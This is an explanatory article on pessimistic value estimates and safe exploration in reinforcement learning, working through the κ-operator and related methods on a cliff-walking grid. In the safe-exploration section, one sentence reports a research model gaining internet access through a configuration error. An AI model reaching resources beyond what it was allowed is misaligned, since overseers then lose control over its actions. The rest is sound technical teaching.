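# Pessimistic value estimates and safety in the early stages of reinforcement learning

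## How an agent learns, and what it means to be safe before harm occurs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns what to do from the consequences of its own actions. It receives a score after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. This works well in a video game, where losing a life does no harm outside the game, but less well for a helicopter or a power grid, because the agent normally learns that an action is harmful by taking it.

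Pessimistic value estimates are one proposed remedy. A value estimate is the agent's running guess at how much reward will follow from a choice, and a pessimistic one is set below the best guess to allow for bad outcomes. Such estimates are meant to keep the agent away from harmful actions early in training, when it has little experience. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simple version, the κ-operator, which values each next state as if another controller might choose the action there. Other researchers set a fixed limit on expected cost and have the agent maximise reward within it, a problem called a constrained Markov decision process.

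All this work is meant, in some sense, to make the agent safer before harm occurs. That can mean at least three different things, and a method can satisfy one of them while violating another. Telling them apart requires a few technical concepts.

### States, actions and Q-values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions open to the agent, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition function P(s'|s, a), which gives the probability that the world then moves to state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In the methods relevant here, the agent does not know R or P at the start and has to learn from experience what its actions do.

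A policy is the agent's rule for acting. Bloembergen's *Reinforcement Learning for Critical Domains* defines it as a mapping from states to action probabilities, so the choice of action can be partly random. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the grid tasks below, γ is 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value in the current state, and an agent with accurate Q-values can act well by taking it.

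The hard part is getting the numbers. The agent starts with arbitrary ones, often all zero, and corrects one of them after every step by temporal-difference learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γV(s') − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and V(s') is the estimated value of the agent's new state. The update target is r + γV(s'). The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old Q-value moves toward that target.

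Suppose a robot on a grid loses 1 point per step. Its Q-value for moving right from its current cell is −11, an estimate that eleven steps remain. It moves right, receives −1, and lands in a cell with an estimated value of −8. The target is −1 + (−8) = −9, slightly better than the old estimate. With α = 0.5, the new Q-value is −11 + 0.5 × (−9 + 11) = −10. The main attraction of this method is that the agent can learn before it reaches its destination.

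An agent that always took the greedy action would never find out whether the alternatives were better. The common fix is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy one. With ε = 0.1 and four possible actions, each action has a 2.5% chance of being picked at random, which brings the greedy action's total probability to 92.5%.

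Exploration is hard to avoid because the standard proofs that temporal-difference methods converge to the correct values require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. When one of those actions is stepping off a ledge, the proofs apply only if the agent steps off it repeatedly.

### Three ways to value the next state

The worked example assumed the value of −8. A state's value depends on what the agent will do there, and the standard algorithms make different assumptions about this. Suppose the cell the robot has landed in is directly above a drop, and its four Q-values are −8 for right, −10 for up and left, and −100 for down.

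Q-learning's target is r + γ max Q(s', a), which uses the highest estimated action value in the next state. This assumes that the agent will take the best action there, even if it is exploring and sometimes will not.

SARSA uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually picks next, even if it picks at random. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the quantities used in the update. Usually the next action is "right" and the target matches Q-learning's. Once in forty visits it is "down", and the target drops sharply.

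Expected SARSA removes the randomness of sampling the next action by averaging the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. With ε = 0.1, the average is 0.925 × (−8) + 0.025 × (−10 − 10 − 100) = −10.4.

| Method | Value of next cell | Update target | New Q-value (old: −11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −8 | −9 | −10 |
| SARSA, next action right | −8 | −9 | −10 |
| SARSA, next action down | −100 | −101 | −56 |
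| Expected SARSA | −10.4 | −11.4 | −11.2 |

So the same experience makes the step toward the drop look better under Q-learning and slightly worse under Expected SARSA. Q-learning updates use only the highest action value in the next cell, so as long as some other action there looks better, the −100 stays in a single table entry and doesn't affect the values of neighbouring cells. Expected SARSA passes a fortieth of the −100 back at every update, which is enough to make the whole edge unattractive.

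Bloembergen explains the difference between SARSA and Q-learning by distinguishing the behaviour policy, which the agent follows to collect experience, from the target policy, which it is trying to learn. SARSA is "on-policy" because the two policies are the same, whereas Q-learning is "off-policy" because the agent behaves with some randomness but learns the values of a policy that has none.

SARSA and Expected SARSA have the same average target, but SARSA's individual targets swing between −9 and −101. *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) showed that averaging lowers the variance of the updates, so the agent can use a higher learning rate and learn faster. In a deterministic environment, where each action always has the same result, the variance falls to zero and the agent can use a learning rate of 1. This matters for early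 safety because an agent that can learn fully from one bad experience needs fewer of them.

### The cliff grid

Most of the evidence on the κ-operator with a single agent comes from one small task, cliff walking, which takes place on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. *Mini Project*, a public notebook of exercises on the task, numbers the 48 cells from 0 to 47, with the goal at 47 in the bottom right corner. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the ten cells between start and goal are the cliff. It can move up, down, left or right. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. A step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the episode ends only when it reaches the goal.

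The agent cannot walk along the bottom row, so it must climb at least one row, cross eleven columns and come down again:

- Up one row, right eleven, down one: 13 steps, along the very edge of the cliff.
- Up two rows, right eleven, down two: 15 steps, with one row of floor between the agent and the edge.
- Up three rows, right eleven, down three: 17 steps, along the far wall.

An agent that never errs should take the 13-step route, for a return of −13. An agent that explores with ε = 0.1 should not. On the edge route it makes ten moves from cells directly above the cliff, and one from the start cell, where a step to the right is also a fall. Each of these eleven moves carries a 2.5% chance of the wrong random action. Multiplied out, that is a fall on roughly one attempt in four, at 100 points a time, to save two steps. On the 15-step route a stray step down only puts the agent on the edge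 row, and a second has to follow before it falls. (The start cell remains exposed on every route.)

Q-learning nevertheless settles on the edge route and keeps falling off for as long as it explores, while SARSA and Expected SARSA learn a longer way round. Q-learning's values are correct for an agent with perfect control of its actions, but not for this one, which sometimes acts at random. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both kinds of method end up on the 13-step edge route.

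### Deviations and hazards

The cliff in this grid is a hazard, meaning a state or action that carries a large penalty. The agent can fall because it chose an action that leads off the cliff, or because of a deviation, which is an action executed in place of the one it chose. Much of the confusion about early safety comes from failing to distinguish these two causes. Random exploration produces deviations, and so can a hardware fault, an attacker who seizes the controls, or a mistake by a partner who shares them.

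An experienced agent on the edge route falls because of a deviation. Its Q-value for stepping down is large and negative, so it does not choose that action, but the step happens anyway. A new agent can fall without any deviation, because it cannot yet tell the cliff cells from any others and stepping into one may well be its greedy choice. Allowing for deviations by keeping some distance from known hazards therefore helps the experienced agent but not the new one, which has not yet learned where the hazards are.

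Klima and colleagues use the term "significant rare event" for two different things. In the derivation of their method, it means that another controller takes over, through a failure or an attack. In the description of the experiments, it means the cliff itself. They claim in the abstract that the agent can learn a robust policy "without actually observing" such an event, and a reader who has the cliff in mind will think the method does much more than it does. The agent can do without observing a takeover because the method uses the agent's own Q-values to compute the damage an attacker could do, but the agent must still learn those Q-values or be given them.

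### The safe-exploration problem

The wider problem was already known as safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour of machine-learning systems. In safe exploration, the designer has specified the right objective, and the harm comes from acting on too little data. The task is to ensure that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

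The word "outweigh" implies a comparison, so this standard tolerates some harm. One fall in the cliff grid would probably be acceptable, because the agent loses 100 points but learns a lot and can walk again from the start. A crash would be more serious for the robot helicopters in the same paper, because a crashed helicopter can't simply start over.

Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy explores by picking actions at random, and other methods treat unexplored actions optimistically. More sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows a bad plan coherently over many steps can get into more danger than one that acts at random. Engineers often deal with this by hard-coding safe behavior, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it is too close to the ground. That works when only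 a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. For an agent that runs a power grid, there may be too many possible failures to list.

Yet it often takes very little knowledge to recognize danger in advance. In the paper's example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to tell that the book is safer. The open question is how to give an agent that knowledge, or a substitute for it.

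Harm during training is also a present concern. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained internet access through a configuration error.

### Three meanings of "before"

Saying that an agent is safer before harm occurs may mean that it is safe before any loss of control. For example, a robot whose controls have never failed in training may still keep a row of floor between itself and a cliff in case they do. To do this, it needs a description of the possible failure, which the designer supplies, and it needs to have learned where the cliff is, possibly by falling off it fifty times while exploring. Klima and colleagues claim this kind of safety for the κ-operator. It is useful for protecting a power grid, because attacks are rare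 and the agent may be unable to learn during one, which makes waiting to learn from attacks a poor plan.

A stronger claim is that the agent is safe before it has encountered the hazard, so that the robot avoids the cliff without ever having fallen. Because it hasn't learned from a fall, its caution must come from something else: a rule, a demonstration, a simulator, a resemblance to dangers it has already met, or a general tendency to avoid whatever it has not tried. Amodei and colleagues had this kind of safety in mind when they proposed a set of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm, but the catastrophes follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent could predict and avoid them.

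The third claim is that the agent does less total harm over the early part of training. It can fall on its first attempt and still satisfy this claim if it falls less often afterwards than a comparable agent would.

None of these implies the others. A designer who fences off the cliff in software prevents first contact by choice. But if the agent walks along the fence and a motor fault carries it over, it was not safe against loss of control. Conversely, an agent that learns about the cliff by falling off it, and afterwards always keeps well away, did not avoid first contact but does guard against loss of control.

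Experiments mostly measure total reward. Following van Seijen and colleagues, Klima and colleagues reported two figures for each method. Early performance is the average return over the first 100 training episodes. Converged performance is the average over 100,000 episodes, which is long enough in most cases for learning to settle. The distinction matters for safety because early losses barely affect the longer average. If an agent lost an extra 100 points in each of its first 100 episodes, its average over 100,000 would drop by only 0.1 points.

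Early performance is the better guide to harm in training, but it measures average return, not the number of accidents. An agent that falls on its first move and then walks the edge route scores −113, and so does one that wanders for 113 steps without falling. A method can therefore improve its early score by falling less or by finding the goal sooner, and you cannot tell from the score alone which happened or when the first fall occurred.

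## How a pessimistic update target works

The update targets described so far differ only in how they value the next state, and none accounts for actions that a fault or an attacker might force on the agent. A pessimistic target accounts for them by replacing V(s') in r + γV(s') with a lower value, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

The design choice is how far below the ordinary target to set the pessimistic one. The earliest proposal based it on the worst possible outcome, and later proposals have set it closer to the ordinary target.

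### Valuing an action by its worst outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the standard practice of judging policies by their average result. A policy can have a good average and still occasionally lead to disaster. He proposed the minimax criterion, under which the best policy is the one whose worst possible result is least bad. For this criterion he gave a counterpart to Q-learning, called Q̂-learning (read "Q-hat"), which finds policies that minimise the worst-case total discounted cost.

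Heger worked with costs. In terms of reward, the rule is usually written as

Q̂(s, a) ← min [ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s', a') ]

The table starts with values that are too high. When an action produces a target below its current entry, the target replaces the entry completely, with no learning rate. Otherwise, the entry stays the same. Values can therefore only fall, so later good outcomes can't undo a bad one.

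Suppose a robot walks along the edge of the cliff, and when it tries to move right, a motor fault throws it over one time in a thousand. Ordinary Q-learning lowers the value of moving right by about a tenth of a point, because it averages a loss of roughly 100 over a thousand moves. Q̂-learning lowers it by the full 100 the first time the fault occurs and leaves it there. If the fault occurs in only that one cell, Q̂-learning is a reasonable way to make the robot very cautious.

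The worst-case criterion stops being reasonable if a fault can strike anywhere and replace the chosen action with any other. Any move might then take the robot in any of the four directions, so all four actions have the same worst possible outcome. The criterion doesn't account for how unlikely the fault is, so it provides no basis for preferring one action over another, even on the far side of the grid. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on how to take the variability of returns into account, calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

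### Mixing the best and the worst

The obvious repair is to give the bad case a weight. Chris Gaskett did this in 2003 with β-pessimistic Q-learning, whose target is usually written as

r + γ [ (1 − β) max Q(s', a') + β min Q(s', a') ]

With β = 0 this is Q-learning. With β = 1 the agent values every next state by the worst action available there, as if it had no control over what it does next. Values in between give a weighted average of the best and worst actions' Q-values. In the earlier example, the cell above the drop has Q-values of −8 for right, −10 for up and left, and −100 for down, so its value is −8 at β = 0, −17.2 at β = 0.1, −54 at β = 0.5 and −100 at β = 1.

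The β target takes the minimum over the agent's own actions in the next state, whereas Heger's method takes it over the possible outcomes of an action, which the agent learns about by seeing them happen. With the β target, the robot can therefore allow for a motor fault it has never experienced, provided it has learned that "down" is a terrible action in that cell.

### The κ-operator

Klima and colleagues describe their Q(κ) method as comparable to Gaskett's, and in this form the two methods calculate their targets in the same way. They add a general operator, of which Q(κ) is one example, and interpret the weight κ as the probability that somebody or something else will choose the agent's next action.

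In the general form there is a set C of possible controllers. Each controller σ is a policy, so it assigns a probability σ(s, a) to each action in each state. One of them is the agent's own policy π. In state s, controller σ is in charge with probability p(σ|s). The value of the state is then an average over the controllers, and for each controller an average over the actions it might take:

V^κ(s) = Σ_σ p(σ|s) Σ_a σ(s, a) Q(s, a)

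The agent replaces V(s') in the update target with V^κ(s'). Exactly one controller acts at each step, whereas in some earlier work on robust reinforcement learning, the agent and a "disturber" act simultaneously and the result depends on both.

A controller can be any policy the designer can write down. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible takes the action with the lowest Q-value. The designer could model a broken motor as a controller that picks actions uniformly at random. Each controller's probability of being in control can depend on the state, so a robot could be more likely to lose control in a corner of a building where its radio link tends to drop.

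For the methods they analysed and tested, Klima and colleagues cut this down to two controllers, the agent and an attacker who minimises the agent's return, and made κ the same in every state. (*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* uses the same kind of replacement, with an adversarial action executed with probability ρ.) Two learning methods follow, depending on how the agent values its own turns. Q(κ) builds on Q-learning:

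V^κ(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a)

Expected SARSA(κ) allows for the agent's exploration as well, by averaging over its policy π in place of taking the maximum:

V^κ(s) = (1 − κ) Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a)

The following comparison applies each method to the cell above the drop, with κ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.5 and an old Q-value of −11 for the step into that cell.

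| Method | Value of next cell | Update target | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −8 | −9 | −10 |
| Expected SARSA | −10.4 | −11.4 | −11.2 |
| Q(κ) | −17.2 | −18.2 | −14.6 |
| Expected SARSA(κ) | −19.36 | −20.36 | −15.68 |
| Q(κ) with κ = 1 | −100 | −101 | −56 |

Expected SARSA is a special case of the general operator in which a random controller replaces the attacker and takes over with probability ε. This is equivalent to epsilon-greedy exploration. With ε = 0.1 and an average of −32 across the four Q-values, the cell's value is 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−32) = −10.4, the same as in the second row. Expected SARSA is therefore already slightly pessimistic because it accounts for the agent's own mistakes, and Expected SARSA(κ) also accounts for an attacker.

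As κ goes to zero, each κ method approaches the ordinary method it builds on, and as ε goes to zero, Expected SARSA(κ) approaches Q(κ). Klima and colleagues caution that this holds only in the limit. During learning, two methods with nearly equal targets can develop differently, and they can settle on different policies with the same values.

Q(κ) is easier to understand after a small rearrangement:

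V^κ(s) = max Q(s, a) − κ [ max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) ]

The agent values the state as Q-learning would, then subtracts κ times the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. Where all actions have similar results, the gap is small and a loss of control does little damage, so the state keeps almost its full value. Above the drop, the gap is 92 points, so with a κ of 0.1 the agent subtracts 9.2. The operator therefore makes the agent avoid particular places without greatly lowering its value estimates everywhere.

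### Why one table is enough

An agent can prepare for an attacker without a second table for the attacker's values or any experience of attacks. Some methods do need more. Minimax-Q, an earlier algorithm for two players with opposed interests, takes its minimum over the opponent's own actions, so its table must cover both players' actions.

The κ methods avoid this by assuming that the attacker seizes the agent's controls, can do only what the agent could have done, and wants the exact opposite of what the agent wants. The agent's table then already contains everything the attacker needs, because Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of what follows if action a is executed in state s, applies whoever chose the action. In each state, the agent uses the highest entry to find its own best action and the lowest to find the attack it is most vulnerable to. It learns both policies at once but carries out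 only its own.

The attacker should choose the action with the lowest Q-value even if it might get further chances later. The update targets for each Q-value already include a probability κ of a takeover at every later step, so the agent's estimate of the damage from stepping down includes whatever the attacker could do afterwards.

Klima and colleagues compare this to a standard assumption in security games, which are mathematical models of guards and intruders. The defender commits to a plan, and the attacker observes it and responds as damagingly as it can. This assumption is cautious, because a real attacker may know less, but it can also be wrong. An attacker who wants to steer a delivery robot to a particular warehouse may not choose the action that is worst for the robot. The general operator can handle this if the designer supplies the attacker's policy. Klima and colleagues suggest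 that an agent might also learn this policy by modelling its opponent from experience, but the agent would then again have to observe attacks first.

The operator also assumes that, with κ the same in every state, the chance of a takeover at each step doesn't depend on who controlled the previous one. With κ = 0.1, an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling three steps in a row from any given starting step. A real intruder in a control system would probably stay for more than one action. Klima and colleagues list attacks that last several steps as a possible extension.

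The state could instead record who is in control, but this would double the number of states, and the agent would have to experience takeovers to learn the values of the extra half. Other researchers have used a simulator to show the agent more rare events than it would normally meet. The κ-operator needs no extra states, experience of takeovers, or simulator, because the designer writes the takeover into the update by hand. The agent needs a description of who might seize the controls but not of the grid, so the method is "model-based" about takeovers and can remain "model-free" about the environment.

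If takeovers do happen in training, the agent should record each outcome under the action that was executed, provided it can tell which one that was. Suppose it chose "right" and a fault moved it down into the cliff. It should record the −100 under "down". Recording the loss under "right" would count the danger twice, because the fault would lower the Q-value for moving right and the operator already adds an allowance for takeovers.

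### Convergence when κ goes to zero

A changed update target might never settle, or might settle on nonsense. Klima and colleagues proved two results that rule this out under stated conditions. In the first, κ shrinks to zero during training, and both methods converge to Q*, the correct values for the ordinary problem with no attacker. The conditions are:

- The sets of states and actions are finite, and rewards are bounded.
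- For every state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth update satisfies this for n above 1.
- κ converges to zero.
- For Expected SARSA(κ), exploration also fades out, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The argument is short once the target is written as a maximum minus a penalty. Let Δ be the largest error anywhere in the current Q-table. The existing proof for Q-learning shows that the expected error of a new target is at most γΔ, so errors shrink over time if γ is below 1. The Q(κ) target differs from the Q-learning target by γκ times the gap between the best and worst actions. Its expected error is therefore at most

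γΔ + γκ × (largest gap in any state)

Pessimism adds the second term. If the largest gap is 110 points and γ is close to 1, the term is about 11 when κ is 0.1 and about 0.1 when κ is 0.001. It disappears as κ goes to zero, leaving the ordinary proof. Expected SARSA(κ) has an extra term for exploration, so its exploration has to fade as well.

So a designer can start training with a high κ and lower it gradually without losing anything in the end, but the agent also finishes with no protection. On the cliff grid it would finish with the same values as Q-learning, which favour the 13-step route along the edge. The theorem doesn't give a speed of convergence, so we can't use it to work out how often the agent falls before its values converge. The condition on learning rates also requires the agent to keep stepping off the cliff, as the standard proofs do.

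### Convergence when κ stays constant

The second result is more useful for an agent that has to remain robust. If κ is constant, both methods converge to Q*_κ, the robust values for that κ. The proof relies on generalised Markov decision processes, a 1997 framework by Csaba Szepesvári and Michael Littman.

To compute a state's value in an ordinary Markov decision process, one averages over the possible next states for each action, weighted by their probabilities, and then takes the maximum over actions. Szepesvári and Littman allowed other operations to replace these two, which gives a different decision problem. They showed that the problem still has a single solution, and that a generalised form of Q-learning finds it, provided that both operations are "non-expansions" and the discount factor is below 1. The learning rates and rewards must meet the same conditions as before, and each next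 state must be a fair sample from the environment's transition probabilities.

A non-expansion is an operation that never enlarges differences. If two Q-tables differ by at most d in every entry, the state values that a non-expansion computes from them also differ by at most d.

The maximum has this property. If a is the best action in the first table, its entry in the second table is at most d lower. The second table's maximum is at least as high as that entry, so it is at most d below the first table's maximum. Swapping the tables shows that it is also at most d above. The same argument works for the minimum.

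Q(κ) weights the difference in maxima by 1 − κ and the difference in minima by κ. Neither difference exceeds d, so the total is at most (1 − κ)d + κd = d, and the weighted average is also a non-expansion. For example, suppose one table has the values −8, −10, −10 and −100 for the cell above the drop, and another has −5, −10, −12 and −96. Corresponding entries differ by at most 4. With κ = 0.1, the cell's value is −17.2 under the first table and −14.1 under the second, a difference of 3.1.

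Klima and colleagues cite the general rule as covering "any linear combination" of non-expansions, which is too broad, since doubling a maximum doubles the differences. The result holds here because the weights are positive and add up to 1. This condition also limits how far one can raise the penalty to make an agent more cautious. If κ could be 2, the value would be 2 min Q − max Q, and a difference of d between two tables could grow to 3d. Repeated updates might then keep increasing the difference.

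The table converges to Q*_κ whatever its starting values, because the update multiplies the next state's value by γ. With γ = 0.9, two tables that differ by at most 4 points produce expected targets that differ by at most 3.6. After fifty rounds of updating every entry, the difference is at most about 0.02.

For Expected SARSA(κ), the operation is a weighted average of the maximum, the unweighted mean over all actions and the minimum, and the same reasoning applies as long as ε is constant. Klima and colleagues conjecture that the method also converges when κ is constant and ε shrinks.

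In this framework, "optimal" means only that the values no longer change when the operator is applied to them. Q*_κ gives the correct values if an attacker takes over with probability κ at every step and does the worst it can. If the true probability is different, the agent has solved a different problem from the one it faces.

The experiments on the cliff grid don't quite meet the theorem's conditions because they use γ = 1, which makes the update a non-expansion but not necessarily a contraction. This is probably harmless, because for any κ below 1 the agent has some chance of being in control for long enough to reach the goal, so episodes eventually end and the totals stay finite. That argument is specific to this grid, though, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

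### When the longer route wins

Convergence shows that there is one set of robust values, but not how an agent will act on them. On the cliff grid, the route along the edge takes 13 steps and the route one row further back takes 15. We can work out by hand, at least approximately, how large κ must be before the agent prefers the longer route.

The following first-order calculation ignores the chance of two or more takeovers on the same trip, so it is accurate only when κ is small.

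The edge route passes through ten cells directly above the cliff. If the attacker takes over in one of them, the robot falls, loses 100 points and has to walk 13 steps from the start, for a total loss of 113 points. Without the takeover, it would have needed between 11 steps (from the first of the ten cells) and 2 (from the last). A takeover therefore loses it between 102 and 111 extra points, or about 106 on average. Over all ten cells, the expected loss is about 10 × 106 × κ. The longer route avoids this loss but takes 2 extra steps, so it should be better when 1,060κ is greater than 2, or when κ is above roughly 0.0019.

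This leaves out some smaller losses. The start cell is exposed on both routes, and a takeover there costs 100 points either way. In all the other cells a takeover can waste at most two steps, one for the wrong move and one to make up for it. Adding everything up gives:

| Route | Steps | Loss from a takeover, added over all cells | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 100 + 1,065 + 2 × 2 = 1,169 | 13 + 1,169κ |
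| One row back | 15 | 100 + 14 × 2 = 128 | 15 + 128κ |

The two losses are equal when 1,041κ = 2, so the threshold is again about 0.0019. With repeated takeovers included, the threshold barely changes, and at κ = 0.0019 the loss is about 15.25 points on either route.

A takeover probability of one in five hundred per step is therefore enough to move the agent away from the edge. This is reasonable because the robot passes ten exposed cells on every trip, so it would fall from those cells alone about once in fifty trips and lose over 100 points each time.

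If a random controller replaces the attacker, the threshold is about four times as high, close to 0.008, because only one random action in four is dangerous. This fits the behaviour of Expected SARSA on the same grid, since ε = 0.1 is far above the threshold and an ε that shrinks toward zero eventually falls below it.

A similar estimate shows when the 17-step route along the far wall is better. One row back from the edge, the attacker needs two consecutive steps to throw the robot off, so the expected loss depends on κ². Over ten cells, at about 110κ² each, this loss exceeds the penalty for two extra steps once κ is above roughly 0.04. Klima and colleagues use κ = 0.1 in most of their experiments, so a Q(κ) agent with correct robust values would keep to the far wall.

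### What the agent does on the edge

This caution affects how the agent values being in a place, but not how it chooses an action once it is there. Suppose κ is 0.01 and a slip has left the robot in one of the ten exposed cells. The operator has already lowered that cell's value by about one point to allow for a takeover there. But the robot runs that risk whichever action it picks, so the penalty gives it no reason to prefer one over another. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, like any other greedy agent.

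That action can still be cautious, because the Q-values include the penalties on the cells that come next. With two more exposed cells ahead, continuing along the edge carries an expected loss of about 2.2 points. This is slightly more than the robot loses by taking two extra steps to go up a row and come down later, so it goes up. With only one exposed cell ahead, the expected loss is about 1.1 points, and the robot continues along the edge.

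The operator doesn't change random exploration either, so the agent can still step off the cliff from any exposed cell, no matter how low a value it has learned for that step.

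## What the agent can avoid before and after its first accident

The calculations so far assume that the agent already knows how bad it is to step off the cliff. A new agent has to learn this by falling, unless the designer supplies the value.

Klima and colleagues write that an agent using their operator learns a robust policy "right from the start". The operator's effect at the start depends on the table's initial values, which they don't report. Zero is a common choice. Teaching material from McGill University (2026) uses it on a similar grid, with a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1. These settings make the first accident easy to trace by hand.

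### Before the first fall

Cells A and B are neighbours on the edge, with B to the right of A and the cliff below both. When the agent first enters A, all four Q-values there are zero, so all four actions tie as the greedy choice. The agent picks one at random and has a one in four chance of walking off the cliff.

Suppose the agent picks "right", receives −1 and lands in B. The four entries for B are also zero, so their maximum, minimum and any weighted average are zero too. Every method therefore gives B a value of 0, whatever κ is. The update target is −1, and the Q-value for moving right from A becomes −0.5.

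The next time the robot is in A, "right" has a value of −0.5 and the other three actions are still at zero. Moving right was a good choice, but it now looks like the worst one because it is the only action the agent has tried there. Any action's value falls below zero after one try, because no reward on this grid is above −1 and no value starts above 0. A greedy agent therefore tries all four actions in a state before it repeats any of them. By its fourth greedy choice in A, at the latest, it steps off the cliff.

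The pessimistic part of the target does not help here. After the first visit, "right" has the lowest entry for A, so according to the table, the worst thing an attacker could do is move the robot safely along the edge. With κ = 0.1, this lowers the value of A by 0.05 points. The minimum can't select "down" because its entry is among the highest. Raising κ to 1 would only give more weight to the wrong action.

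Reinforcement-learning researchers call starting values like these optimistic, because they are better than anything the agent can achieve. These values make the agent explore the grid thoroughly, including the cliff.

At the start cell this takes almost no time. "Right" leads into the cliff, "left" and "down" run into walls, and only "up" leads to another safe cell. Once the robot has gone up, that action has a negative value. The next time the robot is at the start, the agent prefers any of the other three actions it hasn't tried, so it tries them all before choosing "up" again. Unless a random move takes it upward first, the robot falls from the start cell before its second trip. This is true of Q-learning, Expected SARSA and both κ methods.

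Eleven steps lead into the cliff, ten downward and one from the start cell. Each has its own entry in the table, so the agent learns nothing about the other ten when it falls from one cell. If it takes each step once, it loses 1,100 points, an average of 11 per episode over the first 100 episodes.

The κ-operator therefore accounts for possible deviations, but it can only propagate information about hazards that is already in the table, whatever its source. If the designer enters −100 for "down" in B before training, Q(κ) with κ = 0.1 gives B a value of −10 before the robot has moved.

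### After the first fall

Now suppose the robot steps down from B. It receives −100 and returns to the start cell, whose value is still about zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for "down" in B drops from 0 to −50.

Later, the robot moves from A to B again. The highest entry for B is still about zero, so the update target under Q-learning is −1, the same as if the robot had never fallen. Under Q(κ), the target is −1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −6.

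The difference comes from the weight each target gives to the downward action. The table below assumes that some other action in B is greedy and that the entries for the remaining actions are still close to zero. Its figures are calculated from the formulas and are not experimental results.

| Method | Weight on "down" | Value of B after one fall | Target for stepping into B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | 0 | −1 |
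| Expected SARSA | 0.025 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| Q(κ) | 0.1 | −5 | −6 |
| Expected SARSA(κ) | 0.1225 | −6.125 | −7.125 |

Under Expected SARSA(κ), the agent is in control 90% of the time and explores downward in 2.5% of those cases, which adds 0.0225 to the attacker's probability of 0.1.

This suggests how one accident could prevent later ones. After the first fall from B, the agent won't choose "down" there again, because every route to the goal loses far fewer than 50 points. Any further fall from B has to come from random exploration, which causes one in about forty visits, so the agent has to visit B less often to fall less often.

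Going round B takes two extra steps. After a single fall, Q(κ) subtracts 5 points for B, so the detour looks worthwhile. Expected SARSA subtracts 1.25 points after one fall and about 2 after two, so the robot must fall a second time, and perhaps a third, before the detour looks worthwhile. At one fall in forty visits, that could take another 40 to 80 passes through the cell. Q-learning subtracts nothing, however often the robot falls.

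This argument considers only one cell, and even there the robot has to step into B again before the entry for moving there from A changes. One step takes that entry from −0.5 to −3.25 under Q(κ) and to −0.75 under Q-learning. The gap of 2.5 points is more than the points lost by taking the detour. But the cell above B and the cell to its right have their own entries for moving into B. The robot has to update each one separately, and each extra visit to B carries a small risk of a fall.

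The accident's effect on the value estimates also weakens with distance. If moving right is no longer the best action in A, its value affects the value of A only through the minimum, which has a weight of one tenth. The −50 in B has become about −3 one cell away and contributes about −0.3 to the cell beyond that.

The fall from B did not change the value of "down" in A, which is still zero, so the agent will still try it. Pessimism can therefore reduce repeat falls from a cell where the robot has already fallen, but it has no direct effect on the first fall from each new cell. It might prevent some first falls indirectly, if the robot keeps away from a stretch of the edge and never reaches the cells beyond it. Zero starting values make this less likely, because they draw the agent toward whatever it hasn't tried.

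The learning rate matters about as much as κ, because a cautious target helps little if an accident barely changes the estimates. A first fall lowers the value of a cell by 100 points times the learning rate times the weight on the downward action. With a learning rate of 1, Q(κ) subtracts 10 points after one fall. With a learning rate of 0.1, it subtracts only 1 point, which is less than the detour's penalty. The entry for "down" would then be −10, while the safe route along the edge has a return of −11 from the first exposed cell. The agent could therefore rate the cliff as the better option and step off a second time.

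### Starting from low values

If high starting values send the agent off the cliff, low ones might keep it away. The agent would then give an untried action a low value until it had some reason to raise the estimate.

*Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) shows the drawback of this with an example that has one state and two actions. The left action always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right action always gives 1. Both Q-values start at zero, so a greedy agent makes its first choice at random, and that choice determines whether it learns the best policy. If it goes left, the value of "left" rises above zero while "right" stays at zero. The agent then goes left forever and never learns that the other action gives ten times the reward.

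A starting value of zero is pessimistic here but optimistic on the cliff grid, because the rewards differ. If no reward is ever negative, zero is the lowest possible return, so anything the agent tries will look at least as good as what it hasn't tried.

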